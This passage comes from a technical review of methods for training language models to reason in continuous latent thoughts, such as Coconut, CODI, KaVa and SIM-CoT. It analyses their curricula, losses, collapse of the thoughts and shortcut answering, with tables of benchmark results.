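Chen and colleagues explain the benefit differently. They found that gradients spiked at each stage switch when they reset the optimizer and stayed low when they didn't. They attribute the low gradients to "stale momentum" and argue that the reset supplies a useful shock that pushes the model to explore. But the gradient at a given set of weights doesn't depend on the optimizer's stored averages. Stale averages can only lower it indirectly, by steering the weights to a region where the loss is flatter. A reset also clears both the momentum and the average of squared gradients, so these experiments don't show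 which one causes the problem. Resetting the optimizer still has good support, from two tasks and two research groups, and it adds almost no work to training.

### A proof that the curriculum is necessary

In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) claim to prove that latent reasoning can't be trained well without a curriculum. They also present theorems on how errors build up in continuous states.

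They treat training as imitation. An ideal expert produces a thought $h$ for each question $x$, and a function $V(h)$ equals 1 if the thought leads to the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. A model with parameters $\theta$ has the success rate

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[V(h)]$$

Theorem 5.1 concerns training without a curriculum. It supposes that the model learns by imitating thoughts from a biased source, whose success rate is lower than the expert's by at least $\Delta$. The trained model then stays below the expert by some fixed amount, however much data it sees. Theorem 5.2 supposes that a curriculum supplies $n$ independent samples of the expert's own thoughts. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the success rate of the trained model $\hat\theta$ then approaches that of the expert $\theta^*$:

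$$\mathcal{R}(\hat\theta) \ge \mathcal{R}(\theta^*) - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d \log n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters in a log-linear model, which scores each thought by a weighted sum of fixed features.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 is a single example, so it shows that training can fail but not that it must. The example has three possible thoughts: an expert one, a shortcut and a useless one. Only the expert thought leads to the right answer, but the training data contains only the shortcut. A model that imitates this data learns to produce the shortcut every time, and its success rate goes to zero.

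Answer-only training also differs from the example, because it computes a loss on the answer and doesn't train the model to copy its own thoughts. A shortcut that always gave the wrong answer would have a high loss, so the gradient would push the model away from it. Real models get stuck on shortcuts that give the right answer some of the time.

Theorem 5.2 has a similar gap, because it assumes that training with the curriculum produces the expert's thoughts. Zou and colleagues defend this by arguing that Coconut's loss reaches its minimum only when the model's thoughts match the expert's. But many different sets of thoughts give the text the same probability, so a minimal loss doesn't determine the thoughts. For example, swapping two coordinates throughout the network changes the thoughts but not the probability. The theorem also requires a loss with a single minimum that training can find,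 which rules out the optimisation problems that the curriculum seems to fix. Its conditions don't mention stages, so any method that supplied good thoughts would satisfy them equally well.

CODI is such a method, and it trains in a single stage. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as learning to give the right answer while matching its hidden states at specific steps to those of a teacher that reasons in text. In Aswal and colleagues' comparison, CODI scored 41.8% on GSM8K, six points more than Coconut, so a curriculum is not a general requirement. On ProsQA, however, Coconut did better, scoring 98.0% to CODI's 80.0%. Staging may therefore matter on some tasks, but we can't tell from the theorems which ones. Since CODI's teacher learns from written solutions, its success doesn't show whether latent reasoners can be trained without them.

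### The need for solutions cut into steps

The curriculum requires data that shows where each written step ends. The usual datasets make this easy. In GSM8k-Aug, every step is an equation between double angle brackets, and a program generates ProsQA from graphs it builds, so each link in the path is known. Most other tasks have no such markings, so someone has to obtain worked solutions, choose what counts as a step and decide how many continuous thoughts should replace each one. Chen and colleagues list this reliance on annotated steps as a limit on how far the method can scale.

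Deleting individual tokens avoids having to define a step, but it still requires written solutions and many epochs of training. The working for nine-digit multiplication has a median length of 246 tokens, so removing it at eight tokens per epoch takes about 31 epochs. The 350-token solutions that Yerram and colleagues collected for harder problems would take about 44. Coconut replaces a whole step at each stage, but with three epochs per stage and two thoughts per step, fully converting a ten-step solution would take 30 epochs, and each update would need 21 passes by the end. Hao and colleagues avoided this on GSM8K by converting only three steps and then deleting the rest at once.

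A curriculum may also conflict with earlier training. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) pairs a base model with a second network that works in latent vectors. On GSM8K and ProsQA, where training followed Coconut's curriculum, models that had already had large-scale pretraining in this paired form did worse than models that started from ordinary checkpoints. The same pretraining helped on Countdown, which had no curriculum. The paper suggests that the staged loss conflicts with what the latents had learned to represent, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

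Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, use no written solutions and instead make the problems harder in stages. Their main test is parity, in which the model has to find the product of a row of numbers that are each +1 or −1. In phase $k$, only the first $k$ numbers vary and the rest are +1. Once the model can solve that phase, its last hidden state becomes a new continuous thought. The next phase lets one more number vary, so the model only has to multiply the product it already has by that number.

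Parity offers a firmer argument for staging than Zou and colleagues' theorems do. If the product covers an unknown subset of $k$ numbers out of $n$, standard gradient training is known to need at least on the order of $n^k$ examples to learn it directly. Gatmiry and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 20 numbers, and its accuracy stayed near 100% through all 20 phases. Without thoughts, accuracy fell steadily over the same sequence of problems, and when training used the full problem from the start, accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. They also report that their method matches or beats latent reasoners that learn from written steps on graph search and multi-digit addition.

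Training on harder phases could overwrite the thoughts learned in earlier ones, so the training program retests the model on every completed phase and returns to any where performance has dropped. This was essential on the graph task when gradients flowed back through only the most recent thoughts to save memory. When the question listed the possible answers, models learned to copy one of them, so the researchers had to hide the options in some examples.

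Someone still has to supply problems of graded difficulty in place of written solutions. These are easy to make for parity, because fixing one more number at +1 gives a simpler problem whose answer is a step towards solving the harder one. For the egg problem, someone would have to write separate questions about how many eggs Ana bought and how many she had left to sell.

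## Building targets for continuous thoughts from written reasoning

In the egg problem, Coconut uses the three equations only as text for the model to predict after its thoughts. Researchers have also built training losses that use such equations to evaluate the thoughts themselves. For 24−9=15, a loss can compare a thought with the hidden states a network computes while reading the equation, or with the embeddings of the equation's tokens. It can also measure how well a second network writes out the equation from the thought alone.

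### Matching a teacher just before the answer

In CODI, one network works as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it reads the question and the written steps and learns to predict the steps and the answer. As the student, it reads the question, produces six continuous thoughts and learns to predict the answer. Both then process the same prompt, "The answer is:". A third loss compares their hidden states at the colon, the position that produces the first answer token:

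$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\big\rVert_1}{\sigma_l}$$

The norm adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the teacher's state as a constant, so this loss moves the student towards the teacher but not the teacher towards the student. Dividing by $\sigma_l$, the standard deviation of the teacher's states at layer $l$, keeps layers with large values from dominating the loss. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the prediction losses from the teacher's and student's tasks. All six thoughts are present from the first update, so CODI needs no stages or optimizer resets.

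Shen and colleagues chose the colon because earlier research had found that the hidden state there holds more information than the model's output does. They also derive that written reasoning shifts this state by an added vector, which the student could learn to reproduce. Their derivation leaves out the softmax in attention, but a similar result holds with it. An attention head returns a weighted average of vectors. If a share $\lambda$ of the weight falls on the reasoning, the output for a given query is

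$$a_{\text{CoT}} = a_0 + \lambda\,(r - a_0)$$

where $a_0$ is the output without the reasoning and $r$ is the average over the reasoning alone. This shows that there is a shift to learn, but not that six thoughts can produce it.

The teacher never sees the last written step. For the egg problem it reads 4*6=24 and 24−9=15, but not 15*2=30. If it could read that equation, it could copy 30 into the answer, and its state at the colon would contain little of the reasoning. Keeping the last step cut GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K by 12 points:

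| Variant of CODI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.7% |
| Separate teacher, trained alongside a student that also learns to write steps | 42.7% |
| No projection network between thoughts | 42.5% |
| Separate teacher, trained beforehand, with a student that also learns to write steps | 42.2% |
| Last written step kept | 31.7% |
| Separate teacher, trained beforehand, with a student that never learns to write steps | 27.1% |
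| No matching loss | 24.5% |
| No reasoning at all | 19.1% |

Whether the teacher and student share one network matters little as long as the student also learns to write solutions. Removing either the matching loss or the practice at writing solutions lowers the score by more than 16 points. Without the matching loss, the model still writes good solutions but doesn't carry that skill over to its continuous thoughts.

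GPT-2 scored 44.1% with written reasoning, so CODI almost matched it. On Llama-3.2-1B, CODI scored 55.6% and written reasoning scored 61.6%. The gap was larger when Yerram and colleagues retrained CODI on the instruction-tuned version of that model, where the scores were 53.0% and 61.9%. CODI also did much better than stepwise internalization with solutions written in sentences, scoring 35.3% on GPT-2 compared with 3.2%.

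In CODI, the thoughts only have to bring the colon's state close to the teacher's. No individual thought has a target, and many different sets of thoughts could produce a close match. The teacher's state is still a much more detailed target than an answer token, because it has 768 coordinates at each of GPT-2's 12 layers. The matching loss may also avoid the gradient starvation that weakens answer-only training. The gradient of an absolute difference stays the same size until the difference reaches zero, so an easy shortcut to the answer wouldn't remove it. Shen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

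Intermediate results do appear in the thoughts. Among correctly answered problems with one intermediate result, that number was among the five tokens closest to a thought 97.1% of the time. For problems with three, the match rate was 75.0%. The colon isn't always the best place to match, though. Some answers begin with a minus sign, and removing those problems improved performance, which suggests that useful information can also be one token later.

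### Copying the teacher's keys and values

*KaVa* (Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues, 2025) gives the continuous thoughts their own training targets. In every attention head, each position has a key, which determines how strongly later positions attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The model stores both in a cache. Answer tokens can access a thought only through its keys and values, so a loss on the cache acts on the part of the thought that the answer can use.

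The teacher's cache has one entry per written token, usually more than there are thoughts. For each head and layer separately, KaVa keeps the $M$ entries that score best on two criteria: the answer attends to them, and their keys differ from the others. With $M$ thoughts, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KV}} = \frac{1}{2M}\Big(\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\tilde K_{\text{teacher}}] - K_{\text{student}}\big\rVert_p^p + \big\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\tilde V_{\text{teacher}}] - V_{\text{student}}\big\rVert_p^p\Big)$$

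where $\tilde K$ and $\tilde V$ are the shortened caches and $p$ is 1 or 2. Because the heads choose independently, one thought's target can combine keys and values from several different tokens. KaVa adds this loss to CODI's and computes its 24 thoughts in three parallel passes. It reached these accuracies on GSM8K, with all three models in their instruction-tuned versions:

| Model and training traces | Written reasoning | No reasoning | CODI | KaVa |
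|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, equations | 50.6% | 31.5% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sentences | 48.5% | 31.5% | 20.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, equations | 61.6% | 30.9% | 55.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentences | 53.2% | 33.1% | 49.7% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, equations | 73.2% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sentences | 68.4% | 41.7% | 55.9% | 60.0% |

The Qwen results probably exaggerate KaVa's lead. Kuzina and colleagues ran CODI on Qwen with settings taken from Llama-3.2-1B and searched only over learning rates, but they also tuned the new loss for KaVa. CODI scored 20.2%, well below the score without any reasoning, which suggests that CODI was badly tuned or unstable.

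A cleaner test on Llama-3.2-1B kept the parallel thoughts and changed only the losses. CODI's matching loss alone gave 53.4%, the cache loss alone gave between 52% and 53%, and the two together gave 56.5%. Adding the cache loss to CODI's loss gains about three points, which is modest but believable. The equation traces are also an easy case for KaVa, because they average about 25 tokens and it has 24 thoughts. Shortening the cache usually removes nothing, so each thought can stand in for roughly one token. Traces written in sentences do need compression, and KaVa's advantage over CODI on Llama-3.2-1B grew from 0.9 points on equations to 6.0 on sentences.

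### Distance and reconstruction under one curriculum

It's also possible to build a target for each thought from the text of the step it replaces. If step $S_k$ consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, their average embedding is

$$\bar e_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e(w_j)$$

With a decoder $D$ that writes the step from the thought $z_k$, the distance and reconstruction losses that failed to help answer-only training are

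$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \lVert z_k - \bar e_k \rVert_2^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\log D(S_k \mid z_k)$$

The distance loss sets a specific target for the thought, while the reconstruction loss allows any thought from which the decoder can recover the tokens. The decoder trains together with the main model, and its gradient flows back into the thought. The model doesn't need the decoder to answer questions.

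Chen and colleagues also added each loss to the staged curriculum. GPT-2's best accuracies on GSM8K were:

| Loss added to the curriculum | Thoughts per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 23.2% |
| None | 1 | 31.2% |
| Reconstruction | 1 | 34.9% |
| Reconstruction | 2 | 39.1% |
| Written reasoning, for comparison | – | 43.1% |

With one thought per step, reconstruction raised the score by 3.7 points and distance lowered it by 8.0. The 39.1% result used two thoughts per step with reconstruction, but Chen and colleagues don't report two thoughts per step without it. Some of the extra 4.2 points may come from the second thought.

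The distance loss also made the steps harder to recover from the thoughts, even though it was meant to tie each thought to its step. A small transformer trained to read steps from the frozen thoughts had a loss of 1.097 after distance training, 0.722 with the curriculum alone and 0.375 after reconstruction training. The low loss after reconstruction training is expected, since those thoughts had already been trained with a decoder.

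Both added losses had a weight of 1.0, and the paper doesn't report trying other weights. A squared distance and a log-probability have different scales, so equal weights don't mean that the two losses affect the thoughts equally. A weaker pull towards the average might have done less damage.

### Two steps with almost the same average

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with these values:

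| Token | Embedding |
|---|---|
| 24 | (2.4, 0.1) |
| − | (0, 1) |
| = | (0, −1) |
| 9 | (0.9, 0.3) |
| 15 | (1.5, 0.2) |
| 8 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 16 | (1.6, 0.2) |

The five tokens of 24−9=15 add up to (4.8, 0.6), so their average is (0.96, 0.12). If Ana had used 8 eggs instead of 9, the step would be 24−8=16, with an average of (0.96, 0.10). The two averages are 0.02 apart. A thought halfway between them has a squared error of 0.0001 against either average, even though the first step leads to an income of 30 dollars and the second to 32.

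Averaging makes such near ties more likely, because changing one of $m$ tokens moves the average by only $1/m$ of the change in that token's embedding. The squared error shrinks by a factor of $m^2$, which is 25 for a five-token equation and far more for a sentence. Averaging also discards token order, so 24−15=9 and 24−9=15 have the same average whatever the embeddings are, even though their results are different.

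Reconstruction penalises the halfway thought much more. If the decoder can't distinguish the two steps, it gives 9 and 8 a probability of about 0.5 each, and that token alone adds $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. Training can lower this loss by moving the thoughts for the two steps apart or by making the decoder more sensitive to the difference between them.

Chen and colleagues also point out that the distance loss penalizes errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a small squared error can lie in coordinates that later layers don't use, or in the few that separate one step from another.

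Squared error also blurs the target when a problem has more than one valid next step. Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction*, point out that it tends to blend the alternatives. The reason is a standard identity. If $\bar e$ varies around a mean $\mu$, then for any fixed prediction $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \bar e\rVert^2 = \lVert z - \mu\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar e - \mu\rVert^2$$

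The second term doesn't depend on $z$, so the best prediction is the mean. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) uses the same result to support averaging, showing that the probability-weighted mean embedding is the best estimate of the next token's embedding. This estimate minimizes squared error, but a point between two valid steps may not represent either of them.

Hwang and colleagues therefore train their predicted vectors through a frozen decoder, using cross-entropy (the log-probability loss on tokens), and *SONAR-LLM* (2025) does the same for sentence embeddings. *Discrete Stochastic Localization for Non-autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains why the choice of loss matters even though squared error and cross-entropy have the same ideal solution in its setting. A model with limited capacity can lower the squared error with a generic vector that doesn't identify any particular token,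 but such a vector can't minimize cross-entropy.

Squared error isn't always harmful. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) finds it essential for a robust latent space, while acknowledging that it doesn't push nearby vectors apart strongly. The targets there are hidden states that a pretrained encoder computes in context, so they can reflect word order, unlike an average of token embeddings.

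### How good is a perfect average?

Chen and colleagues also tested the averages directly. They gave GPT-2 the question and the exact average embedding of every correct step, then trained it to predict the answer. This oracle model reached 41.23%, slightly less than the 43.1% for written reasoning. They conclude that the target loses information needed for reasoning.

That comparison understates the loss. The model with written reasoning has to work out the steps itself, while the oracle is given every step, including the last one, whose tokens normally contain the answer. A model that could read those steps as text would only have to copy a number. (This assumes that the oracle also received the exact averages at test time, which the paper implies but doesn't state.) The oracle still scored only 41%, so GPT-2 could extract little from the averages.

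The oracle still scored 18 points higher than the model trained with the distance loss. That model had to work out the steps and also place its thoughts close enough to the averages, and the experiment doesn't separate the two difficulties.

Hwang and colleagues trained GPT-2 to compress a reasoning step into a single vector and write it out again, and it recovered the original text with high fidelity. The result above therefore doesn't mean that one vector is too small to hold a step. Averages over very short spans can also work. Yerram and colleagues' C-MTP takes averages of two tokens as input and predicts the tokens with cross-entropy. It reached 53.3% on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 41.2% for CoLaR, which fits a Gaussian distribution to such averages.

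### Which text the decoder should recover

Reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a thought contains the result of its step. During training, the decoder sees the correct earlier tokens of the step it is writing. When it has to produce 15, it has already seen "24−9=" and may be able to do the subtraction itself. If it does, the thought only needs to contain 24 and 9, and the main model still has no result to use in the next step. The curriculum can help because the model must predict 15*2=30 after the thought. This may be one reason why reconstruction helped with the curriculum but not in answer-only training.

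*CoLT* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, applies this requirement through its decoder, which has to write the next step from the current thought. For the thought that replaces 24−9=15, the first number the decoder has to recover is the 15 in 15*2=30, and no earlier token in that step reveals it. A second loss works in the opposite direction, with the decoder reading the preceding written steps to produce a hidden state and training bringing this state and the thought closer together.

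*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a model to recover either the whole solution from all the thoughts or one randomly chosen step from the thought for that step. Recovering single steps requires exactly one thought per step, so it doesn't work with a fixed number of thoughts. Recovering the whole solution avoids this requirement but doesn't specify which thought should hold which step.

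*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reserves a block of latent positions for each reasoning step and predicts one token of the step at each position, using the model's own output matrix instead of a separate decoder. For the step 24 − 9 = 15, five positions would predict 24, −, 9, = and 15, which preserves the token order that averaging discards. The model never writes these tokens when it answers a question. SIM-CoT, another reconstruction method, uses its decoder mainly to stop thoughts from becoming copies of one another.

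### Every target comes from text

All of these losses require written solutions. The distance loss and step-by-step reconstruction also require knowing where each step begins and ends. CODI and KaVa need only a complete solution, but both do better when the last step is left out, which requires identifying that step.

The targets can also be no better than the text they are built from. Kuzina and colleagues note that reasoning from larger models may contain plausible but false logic, which a student model could learn. Even when Chen and colleagues replaced every written token with its own continuous thought, accuracy only approached that of written reasoning. Latent methods struggle more with harder problems that need longer solutions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Yerram and colleagues found that CODI and C-MTP scored about 12% to 15% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with about 53%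 for written reasoning.

A model can write the solutions instead of people. For MATH, Yerram and colleagues had the model they were about to train write its own solutions, and kept only those with correct answers. This makes solutions easy to get for problems the model can already solve in writing, but it provides no targets for the continuous thoughts on problems the model never solves that way.

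## Collapse and shortcuts as continuous thoughts are added

Each continuous thought gives the model another pass through its layers, so problems with more steps should need more thoughts. But adding thoughts can make training break down, leaving a model that gets most problems wrong. Training can also seem to succeed while the model finds its answers without using the thoughts, a failure that may not show up in its accuracy at all.

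### When thoughts become near copies

In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Coconut on GSM8k-Aug with a growing number of latents. They count two continuous thoughts as one latent, which stands for one written step, so Coconut's usual six thoughts make three latents. Accuracy generally rose from one latent to four, then dropped to 12.5% with five, below the 19.1% that GPT-2 scored in the same paper when it answered directly.

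To see what had gone wrong, they measured the average distance between pairs of thoughts, and the average distance from each thought to the centre of the model's token embeddings:

| Run | Between thoughts | To the centre of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent | 20.30 | 36.20 |
| 2 latents | 23.46 | 28.82 |
| 4 latents | 27.56 | 27.83 |
| 5 latents, normal run | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| 5 latents, failed run | 4.21 | 39.39 |
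| After adding SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 |

In the failed run the thoughts were almost identical and had moved away from the token embeddings. The table also includes a normal run with five latents, so the fifth latent makes training fragile but doesn't always break it. Wei and colleagues don't report how often runs failed.

They also used the model's output matrix to find the eight tokens closest to each thought. In healthy models, the tokens included both numbers and operators, but in failed models they were mostly numbers. If the thoughts hold 24 and 9 but not the minus sign, they are as consistent with 33 (24 + 9) or 216 (24 × 9) as with 15 (24 − 9).

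Wei and colleagues conclude that the thoughts collapse because they lack step-level supervision, but the distances show only that similarity and failure occur together. The thoughts could instead have become similar because the model had already stopped using them, in which case nothing in the answer loss would keep them apart. Similarity also isn't always a fault, since even in working SIM-CoT models, any thoughts left over after the problem is solved repeat the answer.

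### A decoder that tells the thoughts apart

SIM-CoT adds a reconstruction loss to Coconut or CODI, using a decoder with the same architecture as the main model. The trained model runs without the decoder, so SIM-CoT doesn't slow it down.

The reconstruction loss, unlike the answer loss, penalises thoughts that the decoder can't tell apart, and the penalty grows with the number of copies. If five identical latents stand for five different steps, the decoder must split a total probability of at most 1 among those steps, so the loss can't fall below $5 \log 5 \approx 8.05$. Training can get below this limit only by making the latents different enough for the decoder to distinguish them.

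With SIM-CoT, Coconut stayed stable up to eight latents, or 16 thoughts. Accuracy on GSM8K changed as follows:

| Model | Method | Without SIM-CoT | With SIM-CoT | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
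| Llama-3.1-8B | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

Coconut gained eight or nine points with the decoder even though neither baseline had collapsed, so the decoder must do more than prevent collapse. CODI gained much less, probably because its teacher already supplies a detailed target. CODI's gains don't follow model size, and on the 8B model it still trails written reasoning by 7.6 points.

With Llama-3.2-1B as the main model, larger decoders lowered CODI's score to 50.4% (3B) and 50.0% (8B), below its score without a decoder. Wei and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the two models' vector spaces. A stronger decoder may also work out more of the step itself, so the thought needs to hold less information.

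### Accurate answers without the thoughts

Cui and colleagues tested whether trained models depend on their continuous thoughts at all. They compared Coconut and CODI, which they class as weakly supervised, with two strongly supervised methods: CODI with SIM-CoT added, and CoLaR, which trains each thought to match the average of a group of token vectors (five in this test).

They first varied the number of thoughts at test time. On ProsQA, accuracy hardly changed for Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT, even with no thoughts, while CoLaR fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. On GSM8K, more thoughts generally helped every method. CODI on Llama-3.2-1B still solved about 30% of the problems without thoughts, but this is close to the 28.8% that Wei and colleagues measured when they trained that model to answer at once. CODI may also have learned to answer directly, with the thoughts adding to that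 ability.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports the same divide between tasks. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the reasoning short in GPT-2 models and recorded when the answer first matched the one given after full reasoning. On GSM8k-Aug, Coconut and CODI generally needed half to two-thirds of their six thoughts to settle on an answer. On ProsQA, the two models needed almost none, while a model that wrote out its reasoning needed 92% of its steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the logic tasks may be too easy, or that the gains come from how these models are trained rather than from extra computation at test time.

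In a second test, Cui and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 100 in every coordinate. This makes the noise more than 100 times as long as a typical thought. The table gives accuracy before and after the noise:

| Method | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.1% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 20.6% | 97.8% → 89.0% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
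| CODI | 43.6% → 8.9% | 55.6% → 27.5% | 80.8% → 80.8% | 100% → 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 42.2% → 7.1% | 56.0% → 10.1% | 80.6% → 75.6% | 100% → 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 18.4% → 2.8% | 25.2% → 3.3% | 77.5% → 46.8% | 98.2% → 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | 43.6% → 0.1% | 61.7% → 0.0% | 81.0% → 0.0% | 90.6% → 0.4% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. The Llama results on GSM8K support this, since Coconut and CODI kept about half their accuracy under noise, while the strongly supervised methods kept less than a fifth. The pattern doesn't hold on GPT-2, where Coconut lost the largest share of its accuracy. On ProsQA, noise affected SIM-CoT nearly as little as it affected CODI. A decoder may be able to read a step from a thought even when the answer doesn't depend on that thought, as the identifiability argument would predict.

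CoLaR relied on its thoughts most consistently but had the lowest accuracy on GSM8K, so making a model depend on its thoughts doesn't ensure that they are good.

### How the bypass develops during training

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* tracks models through training on ProsQA and tests whether their answers change when a puzzle's correct answer changes. In a puzzle where Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, changing the last statement to "every brimpus is a scrompus" makes scrompus the right answer. A search program confirmed such an edit for 405 of the 500 test puzzles. The main measure, counterfactual responsiveness, is the share of originally correct answers that change to the new correct answer after the edit.

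At the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy, GPT-2 with written reasoning had a responsiveness of 73%. Coconut was the most accurate model on the original puzzles, but its responsiveness was 17%. CODI's was 4% and had been close to zero since the start of training.

Coconut had followed the edits well earlier in training. As training replaced the second and third written steps with continuous thoughts, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Most of this drop came in the first epoch with three thoughts, and two more runs with different random seeds showed the same drop. On Llama-3.2-1B, responsiveness fell by 42 points over the same two stages.

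Several checks link this loss to the removal of written steps. When the researchers trained for six more epochs with two thoughts, responsiveness held steady, then fell as soon as they added a third. The drop was largest on three-step puzzles because they had just lost their last written step. Even before the drop, the thoughts seem to have contributed little. With two thoughts, replacing both with noise of normal length changed only 6.5% of answers. The model probably relied on the remaining written steps to follow the edits.

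The same kind of test gave a different result on arithmetic. The researchers trained one Coconut model on GSM8K problems with two answer options and another on the same problems with open answers. Over training, the share of answers that changed when noise replaced all the thoughts fell from 32% to 10% with two options, but rose from 64% to 87% with open answers. Two options may let the model pick the more plausible number without solving the problem, and ProsQA also has two options. Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning on the two-option problems (86.8% vs. 82.8%), where it relied less on its thoughts, but less accurate on the open ones (35.6% vs. 44.6%).

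To reduce the loss on ProsQA, the researchers trained each thought to predict the first token of the category that the replaced step had reached. Final responsiveness was 30%, compared with 10% under the same schedule without this target. They also tried mixing in examples from earlier stages, which helped only when the model still wrote out some of its steps. They tested each remedy in only a few runs, all with GPT-2 on one task. On GSM8K, Cui and colleagues raised Coconut's accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1% by mixing in earlier examples. Without those examples, Coconut often skips straight to the answer when it gets fewer thoughts than usual, so they think it loses the learned correspondence between its thoughts and the written steps.

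### What an unchanged answer proves

If altering a thought doesn't change the answer, the trained network can produce that answer without the thought's normal content. Such a result shows that high accuracy on ProsQA doesn't depend on a search carried out in the thoughts, which was Hao and colleagues' explanation for Coconut's success. But the thought may still have contributed when it was left unaltered.

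One reason is that other parts of the network can act as a backup. Suppose the fifth and sixth thoughts in the egg problem both hold 30. Deleting either one leaves the answer at 30, although deleting both might not. Li and colleagues set one thought at a time to zero in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models. This changed about 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models on GSM8K, but mostly under 10% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions. They also found that an early thought often affected much later ones directly, whereas written steps mainly affected the next step. Because a thought can affect the answer by several routes, deleting one at a time can understate what they contribute together. Replacing every thought removes this redundancy, but the model can still read the question.

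The final answer is also a coarse measure, because a model can become less certain without changing its choice. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* therefore measures how far noise reduces the odds of the chosen option. In 68 edited puzzles that Coconut had solved before the third thought was added but not afterwards, noise typically reduced those odds by a factor of about 5.5 just before that change, 1.8 just after it, and only 1.2 by late training.

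No test on a finished model can rule out that the thoughts helped during training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second explanation is that predicting written steps after a thought may improve the weights in ways that also help the model answer directly.

A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model was using the thought's content. In Cui and colleagues' noise test, written reasoning scored about 0% on ProsQA, where guessing would give 50%, probably because the noise stopped the model from producing a usable answer. The effect also depends on what replaces the thought. For CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, setting every thought to zero changed 37% of ProsQA answers, but replacing each with the average thought for its position changed only 0.4%. Zeros may disrupt the model simply because it never saw them in training.

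Thoughts from another puzzle are a fairer test, since they resemble the model's usual thoughts but carry different information. When the researchers swapped all of Coconut's thoughts between the original and edited versions of each ProsQA puzzle, only two of 2,430 answers changed. The evidence that models use their thoughts is stronger on open-ended arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could trace a complete valid solution through the question's numbers and the tokens closest to the thoughts in 93% of Coconut's correct answers and 71% of CODI's. Solutions from other problems matched in at most 7% of cases. Finding a solution in the thoughts doesn't show that the model used it, but replacing the thoughts also changes most answers on these problems.

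### Does closer supervision narrow the thoughts?

Cui and colleagues argue that stronger supervision has a drawback. It makes it harder for a thought to be empty, but it may also discourage alternatives, which could limit exploration in reinforcement learning. In one GSM8K problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. A model can first compute either the 30 minutes for crosswords or the 40 minutes for sudokus. The answer loss lets the first thought hold either number or both. If the written solution starts with the crosswords, a decoder trained on it rewards the thought for holding 30 and gives it no credit for 40.

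To test this, they sampled 100 final answers per GSM8K problem and counted how many were different:

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, with earlier examples mixed in | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| CODI | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| SIM-CoT | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| CoLaR | 3.2 | 7.6 |

CoLaR's low count on GPT-2 fits the argument, but on Llama CoLaR produced more distinct answers than CODI. The cleanest comparison is between CODI and SIM-CoT, which here is CODI with a decoder added. The decoder's extra supervision slightly increased the number of distinct answers on both models. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI's stronger shortcuts limit its variety. The count also doesn't show whether a model is weighing several solutions or is merely unsure.

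Li and colleagues found a different ranking on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. When they used a probe to read the thoughts, CODI kept both answers as candidates more than Coconut did. When they instead scored the two answers with the model's output probabilities, one answer dominated from the first few thoughts.

Wei and colleagues found that SIM-CoT moves thoughts further apart, but they compared thoughts for different steps of the same problem. Those thoughts could become more distinct even as each one held fewer alternatives.

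## Feeding output states into a network that expects token embeddings

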